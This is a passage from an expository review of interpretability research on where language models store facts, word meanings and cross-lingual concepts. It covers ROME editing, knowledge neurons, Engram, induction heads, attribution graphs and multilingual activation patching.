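Unlike ablation, which tests whether the model needs a part, tracing tests whether restoring a part can recover the answer when much of the rest is damaged. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at this token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

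"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLPs in the middle layers recall a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any of these MLPs could hold any fact.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite a fact in a single MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the MLP's second matrix W as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. The key is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, averaged over 50 random texts that end with its name. An optimiser finds the new value v* by trying out MLP outputs until the model says "Paris". A penalty keeps it from changing the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower. The new matrix is

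Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C records how strongly the neurons are active, separately and together, in ordinary text. Of all the matrices that map k* to v*, the edited weight matrix changes the other stored values least, in the least-squares sense.

As an example of the formula, suppose a memory has two neurons and two outputs, one for Seattle and one for Paris. The Space Needle's key k* is (1, 1). C has 1 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second neuron's average squared activation in ordinary text is three times the first's. The edit should change the value from (4, 0), which means Seattle, to (0, 4), which means Paris. Then C⁻¹k* = (1, 1/3), its dot product with k* is 4/3, and Λ = (−4, 4) ÷ (4/3) = (−3, 3).

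| Output | Old weights from neurons 1 and 2 | Change | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 1, 3 | −3, −1 | −2, 2 |
| Paris | 0, 0 | +3, +1 | 3, 1 |

For the Space Needle, the new weights give −2 + 2 = 0 for Seattle and 3 + 1 = 4 for Paris, as intended. Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, might have the key (0, 1). Its output changes from (3, 0) to (2, 1), so the model still places it in Seattle, because the formula puts most of the change on the neuron that other texts use less. Without C, the update would have changed both neurons' weights equally, by 2, and the market's output would have become (1, 2), which places it in Paris.

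In GPT-2 XL, no single output represents a city, and the new value affects the prediction only after later layers have processed it. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 false facts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the new answer, on the original prompt and on rewordings, and the percentage in which it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects, whose answers should not change.

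| Edit | Original prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. It still generated text calling the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit. Fifteen volunteers found the text from the ROME-edited model less fluent than text from the model with limited fine-tuning. Each edit also works in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two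 edits.

Researchers still use this equation. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right.

### Enrichment, relation and extraction

Tracing and editing don't show how the model picks one property out of everything it associates with a subject. Given "Beats Music is owned by", for example, a model should answer "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by following the information between tokens in GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Their account has three steps.

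First, the early layers add related information to the model's representation of the subject. Geva and colleagues converted the residual stream at the last subject token into token scores. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark", although the prompt mentioned none of them. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the early MLPs lowered this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention lowered it by less than 30%.

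Second, the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt. Third, attention heads at that token extract the matching property from the enriched subject. To establish this order, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to other tokens across several consecutive layers. Blocking attention to the words of the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect appeared in later layers.

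The output of at least one attention layer ranked the final answer first among all tokens in 68.2% of cases, while the output of an MLP did so in only 31.3%. The right token ranked about 1,000th on average in the enriched subject, so attention heads did more than copy a ready answer. Geva and colleagues also found heads whose weights linked a subject directly to its property in 30.2% of these successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. The GPT-2 links were spread over 150 heads.

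Converting middle layers into token scores is only approximate, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The interventions show without this conversion that both the subject and the relation have to reach the last token. If this account is right, recalling a fact requires early MLPs, attention heads and sometimes later MLPs, and removing any of them could stop the model from recalling it. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) argues that editing research has nevertheless concentrated on MLPs and neglected what attention stores.

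### Editing a fact in the wrong layer

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing locates a fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. Tracing placed many of them in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9, which editing methods usually changed, still worked.

For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. At layer 6, the layer usually chosen for editing, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

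This result arises partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also held for other measures, including success on reworded prompts. Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that should depend more on location, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The strongest relationship came from an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as tracing.

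Defenders of localisation still have several arguments. Tracing pointed to the last token of the subject, and edits do work better there than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues had also predicted that middle layers would be interchangeable, which fits the finding that edits succeed in many of them. Moreover, tracing measures where information about a fact is during a run, whereas editing measures where a change can override it. Since every layer adds to the same stream, a strong enough addition at layer 6 may outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so.

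A successful edit does not prove that the fact is stored where the edit was made. This matters for whether models have separate components, because ROME's success was a main reason for believing that the middle-layer MLPs hold a model's facts.

### Two neurons for "this" and "these"

The argument that models store facts in a separate place also assumes that the same methods would give a different result for grammar. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by applying the methods to grammar.

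Their main example was the agreement between a noun and words such as "this" and "those". They took 283 combinations, such as "those horses", from BLiMP, placed each in 1,000 sentences and ran the search for knowledge neurons on BERT. The search found one neuron, in the eleventh of BERT's 12 layers, for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the combinations with "that". It found another, in the tenth layer, for all the combinations with "these" or "those". It found neither neuron for combinations of the opposite number.

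By several measures, grammatical agreement was about as localised as the facts Dai and colleagues had studied. The neurons for both were in the top layers, which contradicts the idea that BERT handles syntax in lower layers than facts.

When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, "these" and "those" became less likely, and so did "two", "both" and "several", which they hadn't used in the search. Most singular words became more likely. But "scattered" also became less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. I don't find this decisive. "Scattered" usually comes before plural nouns, so a neuron that represented the plural could also make it more likely.

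The edits' weak effects are better evidence against the claim that these neurons store knowledge. Suppressing the neurons changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of sentences. In another group's earlier tests on facts, the knowledge-neuron method had a success rate between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and the test set.

ROME changed the chosen answer much more reliably, but the change was shallow. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL in three ways:

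| Edit | After the edit | On a related prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Canada: Ottawa to Rome | "The capital of Canada is Rome" | "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" |
| For a toothache, see: dentist to lawyer | "I should see a lawyer" | For "tooth pain" or "odontalgia", still a dentist |
| "The authors near the taxi drivers": are to is | "is" | "The pilots near the dancers are" |

The toothache example is the most serious failure of the three. Anyone who believed that lawyers treat toothache would also believe that they treat tooth pain, so the edit must have changed the model's response to particular words. On larger sets of facts, ROME succeeded on the original prompt at least 96% of the time in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2, but far less often when the test used a synonym or reversed the relation. The third example is less of a failure because ROME is supposed to leave other subjects alone.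 That is a problem only when someone wants to change a rule rather than a fact about one subject, such as Pierre Curie.

They also repeated causal tracing on grammatical sentences and no longer saw the division between an early MLP site and a late attention site. This division was also absent for many individual facts.

Niu and colleagues take these results to suggest that one mechanism may handle both grammar and facts. The results remove an argument for separation. If the search for knowledge neurons finds a few neurons in the top layers for agreement as well as for capitals, finding them for capitals doesn't show that the model has a special store of facts. But facts and agreement could still depend on different neurons in those layers. Niu and colleagues didn't test whether removing BERT's plural neuron also stops it from predicting the capital of Ireland.

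### Recitation, facts and reasoning in the weights

Later research has not settled where models store facts. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes the storage as distributed but partly localizable. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites evidence that editing MLPs and attention in deeper layers can work better than editing early MLPs, but still lists the location of facts as an open problem. It also notes that many edits remain superficial, so models can't reason from the new fact. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) raises the possibility that localization is specific to the way researchers test facts, since a subject, a relation and a short answer make an unusually well-defined target.

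A different approach divides the weights by how many texts depend on them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, wrote each MLP matrix as a sum of simple components, much as Bushnaq and colleagues did:

W = Σ cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where the curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢμⱼ

Here v is a component's input direction and u is its output direction. The number μ measures how strongly ordinary text activates v, and λ measures how sensitive the model's loss is to changes along u. Curvature is high if small changes to the component quickly make the model worse on average. A component needed for only one memorised passage has low average curvature, because changing it barely affects the model's performance on other texts.

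Merullo and colleagues removed the components with the lowest curvature from three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and kept those that made up 60% of the total curvature. They used memorised passages to choose the layers, but no examples of facts or reasoning to select the components. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
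| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Facts with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Logic without numbers | 95–106% |

The two rows about facts are a good comparison because both require the model to understand a question and produce an answer. Supplying the source text removes most of the need to recall facts from memory, and it also removes most of the damage from the edit. In one arithmetic problem about sheep, the edited model used the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

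Accuracy fell much more on rarer facts. It dropped by 78% of its original value for the chief executives of companies but barely changed for the largest cities of countries. Common facts may therefore rely on components that the model also uses for many other texts, which would make these facts harder to separate from the rest of the model.

This is a single dissociation, so it doesn't establish that the model has a separate module for facts. The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, and the researchers found no components whose removal harmed logic but spared facts. They didn't test grammar separately, but perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit had some effect on language in general. Merullo and colleagues are cautious about the cause, since the low-curvature components might perform precise calculations instead of storing memorised answers.

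### Engram, a lookup table inside the model

Some designers have built a store of facts into a model instead of searching for one. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed with Peking University. Engram adds a very large table of vectors to a transformer. At each token, the model uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens to find rows in the table. A hash function converts each sequence of tokens into a row number, so the search takes almost no computation.

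The same phrase always retrieves the same vectors, whatever the context, so the model needs a way to ignore unsuitable ones. If h is the residual stream and e the retrieved vector, the model computes a key k and a value v from e, and then a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

Here norm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the number of entries in the vector, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model multiplies the value by the gate, makes a small further adjustment and adds the result to the stream. The 27-billion-parameter version does this at layers 2 and 15.

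Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a model that had no table but was the same size and used the same amount of computation. Both were mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many MLPs and uses only a few of them for any token. Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a test of reasoning. The larger gain in reasoning is surprising for a memory. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that with the table, the early layers don't have to recognise names. Other researchers had found that in an ordinary model, the stream at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represented a country, then a title, and only by layer 6 the person. Engram's layer 5 was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without a table.

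The researchers then switched off the table in the trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension tests, where the supplied text contains the answer. The researchers call the table the primary repository of the model's knowledge.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Like zero ablation, switching off the table gives the later layers activations unlike any they received in training. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and report only the two kinds of task with the clearest results. The loss of facts also has two possible explanations. The table may store the facts, or it may mainly identify names, in which case the MLPs still store the facts but no longer receive a clear enough representation of the subject to retrieve them.

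Engram doesn't separate knowledge from language either. Its gate opens for "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", but also for "By the way", which has no factual content. The table seems to hold fixed sequences of words, some of which name things in the world. Cheng and colleagues did not report whether the model still gets verb agreement right when the table is removed.

### Replaceable memories and brain-inspired experts

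A cleaner separation exists on a very small scale. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) and its successor, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), use a single-layer transformer whose MLP is built in advance to store facts about books and their authors. Training then adjusts the rest of the model around this MLP. To change the facts, the researchers replace the MLP with a newly built one, without further training.

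When they changed 10% of the facts in this way, the model scored 0.999 on a combined measure of new facts, unchanged facts and rewordings. The best method of editing the existing weights scored 0.550, although the best competing method reached 0.847 when the MLP was built differently. Perplexity on words that did not state a fact rose by only 2%. This supports Mahowald and colleagues' engineering argument that a separate store would be easier to update. But the sentences were artificial and all concerned one kind of fact, so the model needed little knowledge of English.

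In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues aimed to build a language model with specialized parts, like the brain's. They split each layer of a pretrained model into four experts, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They then used a training curriculum to specialize each expert. The finished model sends each token to a suitable expert.

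Removing an expert substantially lowered scores on tests of its domain. Users can steer the model by favouring one expert over another, for example social reasoning over logic. On some tests, removing the least relevant expert, such as the social one in mathematics, improved the score. The gain is harder to interpret on MMLU and BBH, where the researchers reported the best score from removing one expert or none. That score can't be lower than the intact model's, and chance alone will often make it higher.

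The team also checked the experts with localizers from neuroscience. These mostly picked out units in the intended experts, but the one for reasoning about other people's beliefs failed to identify the social expert. The team blames the small number of test stories, a weakness that also affected the earlier searches in ordinary models.

These models show that a transformer can work well with its functions in different places, but not that an ordinary transformer is divided the same way. In each case the designers supplied the separate part before the relevant training began, and in two of the three they also decided what it should learn. Removing the part therefore tests whether the design worked. Ordinary training provides no such boundaries. In ordinary models, Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons devoted to whole school subjects, while the circuits for the two tasks about capitals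 overlapped mainly with each other.

A direct test could use DeepSeek's comparison model, which had the same number of parameters as Engram but no table, so the same knowledge had to be stored elsewhere in its weights. Researchers could search for a set of weights, as large as the table, and check whether removing it destroys factual recall and spares reading comprehension to the same extent as removing Engram's table. They would also have to test grammar and remove random weights as a baseline.

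## Following word meaning through the layers and across languages

Before a model can retrieve the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, it has to combine the name's tokens into one representation, as it does for any word that the tokenizer splits. It must then select the sense that fits the context, and a multilingual model may also link the word to its translations. Experiments on these steps test whether a model can separate a word's meaning from its spelling, grammar and language.

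### From word pieces to a word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took English words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token and split them artificially. "Table", for example, became "ta" and "ble". They then compared the model's vector for the split word with its vector for the intact one:

canonicity = cosine similarity between the stream at the last piece of the split word and the stream at the intact word

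They measured this near the top of the network. For the best-scoring fifth of split words, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the worst-scoring fifth. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", but after "advance" and "d" it predicted "raft", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word.

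To find out which components join the pieces, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a piece.

| Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| po + or | 0.91 | err + or | 0.48 |
| fo + lder | 0.94 | fo + od | 0.51 |

They copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed run and measured how much of the gap between the two results this closed. The largest effects were in the model's second layer. In pairs like "poor" and "error", where the first piece differs, copying the attention output closed 53% of the gap. In pairs like "folder" and "food", where the last piece differs, copying it closed only 1%, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

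Three heads supply most of the small attention signal, and their outputs have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the intact word's starting vector, so attention can't be supplying the finished word. Setting the second layer's MLP output to zero at the last piece lowered canonicity substantially, from 0.95 to 0.78. The failed splits in the table scored about 0.5, so the model still recovers much of the word without this MLP. Removing the first layer's MLP had a similar effect, while removing any MLP from the fifth layer on made almost no difference.

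When Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the second MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly. They take this to rule out the key-value memory account, in which the MLP looks up a stored word. But a vector retrieved from memory and added at half strength would also move the residual stream part of the way, so the smooth rise doesn't rule out lookup.

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight families. Models that encode the relative positions of tokens by rotating the query and key vectors needed one to five layers, while those that learn a vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. All the words were English and existed as single tokens, because the method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison. Rare words and names usually have no such version, so models may process them differently.

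The components here differ in whether they move information or combine it, not in whether they handle grammar, meaning or knowledge. Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs also add facts about a subject at the last token of its name. Neither study tested whether the same neurons combine the parts of the name and add the facts.

### Selecting a sense of "lamb"

A complete word can still be ambiguous. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) searched Pythia models for attention heads that help choose a word's sense, using sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". The clue always came before the noun because a decoder can't use later words.

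For each pair of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for "lamb". They then checked how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how closely the two uses were related. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the 14-million-parameter model and 52% for the 410-million-parameter model. By the same measure, agreement between people was 64%.

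Performance rose sharply between about steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. Over the same period, certain heads began to attend from the ambiguous noun to the clue. One head in the smallest model gave the clue 76% of its attention, but when the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of". It had largely been attending to the previous word. A second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that attended to the clue even when other words separated it from the noun, and some did so whether the clue was a noun or a verb.

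Rivière and Trott disabled the most promising heads by setting the matrices that produce their queries and keys to zero, so that the words no longer determined where the heads attended. In the smallest model, this lowered the score more than disabling other heads in the same layer did, by about a fifth of the original score. In the larger model, the extra loss averaged only about 0.1 percentage points of explained variation across layers, and it disappeared in the layer that performed best. The larger model has 384 heads, so others may do the same work or compensate for the disabled ones. The clear causal evidence for sense-selecting heads therefore comes from the smallest model, which is poor at selecting senses.

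The location of these heads also depends partly on chance. Across nine further training runs of the smallest model, sense selection improved at about the same time, but the head that attended most to the clue was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

It is also unclear whether the heads are specific to meaning. During the same part of training, the small models learned to prefer "wooden beam" to "beam wooden", and this preference grew stronger as they got better at selecting word senses. A head that links a modifier to its noun could support both abilities. Rivière and Trott didn't test whether disabling the heads weakens the word-order preference, or whether the heads also act on unambiguous phrases such as "marinated pork".

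### Copying tokens and copying concepts

A model can repeat a passage one token at a time or reproduce its meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that different attention heads do these two things, which the paper calls token induction and concept induction.

Their search used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contained a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random string again. At the end of the second string, the model should continue with "w". The researchers copied one head's output at this point into a run in which the first half of the prompt was different, and measured the probability of "ax" one step later:

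concept score = P(ax, with the head's output copied in) − P(ax, without it)

A head that makes "ax" more likely must carry information about more than the next token. Token heads were identified by using random tokens throughout and measuring the probability of the next one. Token heads attend to the token they are about to copy, while concept heads attend to the end of the word, where the early layers have assembled it.

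The researchers then replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and tested the models on lists of ten words. This table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Giving translations, synonyms or antonyms | Much worse | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

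The first two rows form a double dissociation. After either removal, the model can still copy English words by the other route. Two other models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave similar results, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in a similarly sized Pythia model. The separation was weaker when all the words were single tokens.

A model asked to copy a text may paraphrase it if its token heads are removed. Feucht and colleagues removed 32 of these heads from Llama-2-7B and had it repeat a literary sentence. The model changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", left out "not without pleasure" and rearranged the ending. Llama-3-8B, given a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, rewrote it in a more compact form. The researchers compare this with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. One patient with the disorder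 read "canary" as "parrot". These are selected examples, and removing too many heads stops the copying altogether.

The paraphrase of the literary sentence was still grammatical, so the token heads are not a module for syntax. The experiment separates a text's content from its exact wording.

A follow-up by Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the same heads to extract meaning from Llama-2-7B's vectors. Multiplying each head's output matrix O by its value matrix V, and adding up the products for the 80 strongest concept heads, gives a single map:

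L = Σ OV

The researchers applied L to the vectors for cities and countries, and tested whether Athens − Greece + China came closest to Beijing. This arithmetic gave the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unmodified vectors. A map built from token heads worked better for changes of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both maps could turn a singular noun into a plural, but only the token map worked for verb forms such as "search" and "searches". This makes sense, because a plural noun refers to more than one thing, while a verb's ending mostly marks agreement.

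The result for capitals suggests that the concept heads don't isolate word meaning. The same map captures both family terms such as "uncle" and "aunt" and the fact that Beijing is the capital of China, which is knowledge about the world. The token map doesn't isolate grammar either, since it also helps with spelling tasks such as finding a word's first letter.

### Attribution graphs and the opposite of "small"

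*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) follows a concept through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which connect the features active on one prompt to the model's answer.

The method starts with a transcoder that imitates the model's MLPs with 30 million sparse features. For a given prompt, the researchers keep the attention weights at the values the model actually used and add a correction for whatever the transcoder misses. Each feature then has a linear effect on later ones:

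effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t

The strength includes any influence that passes between tokens through the fixed attention weights. The researchers discard features with little effect on the answer and group the rest by hand, for instance into those for "small" and those for "opposite". The resulting graph describes the substitute network, so they check it against the original model by changing the same features there.

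The researchers gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The French version was "Le contraire de 'petit' est", and the correct completion was "grand". The graphs contained three parts that the researchers could change separately: the operation (finding an opposite), the operand (the word "small") and the output language.

| Part changed | Intervention | Result |
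|---|---|---|
| Operation | Replace "opposite" features with "synonym" features in the middle layers | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Replace "small" features with "hot" features at the word itself | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | Replace the language features in the first few layers | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

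The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the languages share them. But only 10 of the 27 features in the shared groups were influential enough to remain in all three graphs, although 20 were active on all three prompts. Changing the operation also required making the synonym features about four times as active as they are on a normal prompt, which put the model in an unusual state.

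The graphs left out an important step, because keeping the attention weights fixed hides why a head attends to a particular word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

attention score = Σ over pairs (query feature i, key feature j) of their interaction, plus bias and error terms

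The researchers found that a limited set of heads carries information from "small" features to "large" ones. The "opposite" features help direct these heads to the adjective. When the researchers suppressed those features in the French prompt, the model stopped favouring "grand" and instead predicted "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "faible". The heads' effect therefore depends on the task in the prompt, and they don't turn every word into its opposite.

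Using single words makes these experiments easy to interpret but leaves out most of grammar. "Grand" is correct partly because it is masculine, like "petit", and the experiments didn't vary gender or sentence structure. Lindsey and colleagues report gaining satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the example shows that such a mechanism can exist, but not that it is typical.

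They also tested longer texts with a simpler method. For paragraphs on many topics and their translations, they counted the features active in both versions and divided by the number active in either. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, even relative to the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between languages with different scripts. The low overlap in the last layers fits the earlier finding that language-selective neurons are concentrated near the output.

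### Moving a concept between translations

Activation patching between two translation prompts shows when the output language and the concept reach the final token. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

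| Layer copied | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the early layers, copying had no effect because the last token didn't yet contain the relevant information. In the next group of layers it changed only the language, and in later layers it also changed the concept. The order can differ between tasks. Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall in which the concept appeared before the language.

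These results don't prove that "book" has the same representation in every language. The model could have a German version of the concept and convert it into an Italian one. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for the same concept from prompts in five different input languages. If each vector is a shared concept plus a part specific to the language, then

average vector = shared concept + average of the language parts

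and the model should still be able to use it. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a confusing mixture. They put the average in place of "lemon" in the prompt for translation into Chinese, and the model gave the Chinese word for "book" with even higher probability than when they used a vector from one language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain.

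This is strong evidence for a large shared component, though each language may add details that the average removes. The result also held in other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. The evidence comes from simple words, however, and Dumas and colleagues didn't test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

They also put averaged vectors into prompts that asked for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to dictionary entries as the ones it gave for the word itself, or slightly closer. A model can therefore define a concept from a vector that doesn't belong to any single language.

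Feucht and colleagues found that different sets of attention heads carry the concept and the language. Copying the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one made Llama-2-7B give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Copying the outputs of the other set, which helps the model identify the task, changed the output language but not the concept. The strongest concept head in each Llama model was also the strongest task head, so the two sets overlap.

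### The shared space and English

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a model maps different kinds of input into one space for meaning, as some neuroscientists believe the anterior temporal lobes do in the brain. They compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in four models. Translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers.

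One of their tests compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formal descriptions of who sold what to whom. Swapping the two names in the description changes the event but keeps the same words, so matching vocabulary isn't enough to identify the correct description. The vectors were closer to the correct description than to the swapped one, except in BLOOM, an older multilingual model, which did little better than chance. The shared space therefore seems to include some sentence meaning in the stronger models.

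In the same study, Wu and colleagues found signs of English in this space. They converted activations from Llama-3's middle layers into token scores while the model read Chinese text. From about layer 17 until just before the output, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, Chinese was prominent in the middle layers even when the input was English. BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, had no clearly dominant language.

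Researchers disagree about how central English is to these shared representations. Lindsey and colleagues cite Schut and colleagues, who present English as privileged, and Wendler and colleagues, who describe the representations as multilingual but closest to English. Lindsey and colleagues' own results support the second view. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared features for "large" responded to many languages, but English was the default output. The features had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese words, which relied more on extra features for the output language.

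This could also explain the middle-layer scores. If a shared concept is connected most directly to the English word, English will score highest even if the model hasn't translated the text into English. But the bias has practical consequences. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's vectors for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model was writing Spanish or Chinese. The text became more positive, much as it did when they used the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words.

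In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested the role of English by training models on different mixtures of languages. The models used very similar features across languages, and features specific to one language mattered mainly in the later layers, where the model chooses its output words. Models trained without any English developed a shared space with the same structure, so the prominence of English in Llama probably reflects how much of its training text was in English.

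## Tracing the source of a meaning the model states

A language model can use "bank" correctly and explain what it means, but it might rely on different parts of the network for each. Dumas and colleagues showed that a model can define a concept from a vector averaged over several languages, so the internal representation of a concept can be enough to produce a definition. But models may not normally produce definitions this way, since their training text contains many dictionary entries and a model could complete "A bank is" from those alone. To find out, a researcher has to alter the parts that let the model use the word and check whether its definition changes too.

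### Switching the sense of "bank"

This test requires only two prompts that differ in one word. A model should assign "muddy" a higher probability than "closed" after "The rowers reached the bank. It was", and a lower one after "The robbers reached the bank. It was".

The researcher first looks for the parts behind this choice. She runs the sentence about rowers, replaces the activity of one part at "bank" with its activity from the sentence about robbers, and measures how far the preference moves towards "closed". She then repeats the search with a different ending, "In this sentence, 'bank' means the", and measures the preference for "side" (of a river) over "building". Finally, she alters only the parts from the first search and measures both preferences again. If d is the difference between the scores of the two answers, then

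share switched = (d for rowers − d after the alteration) / (d for rowers − d for robbers)

A share of 0 means the alteration had no effect, and 1 means it had the same effect as changing "rowers" to "robbers". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Preference | Rowers | Robbers | Rowers, after the alteration | Share switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Muddy" over "closed" | 4 | −4 | −2 | 0.75 |
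| "Side" over "building" | 5 | −5 | 4 | 0.10 |

This model would continue the sentence as if the bank were a lender but still define "bank" as the side of a river. Its definition would therefore depend mostly on something other than the altered parts. If both shares were about 0.75, the way the model uses the word and the way it defines it would probably have a common source.

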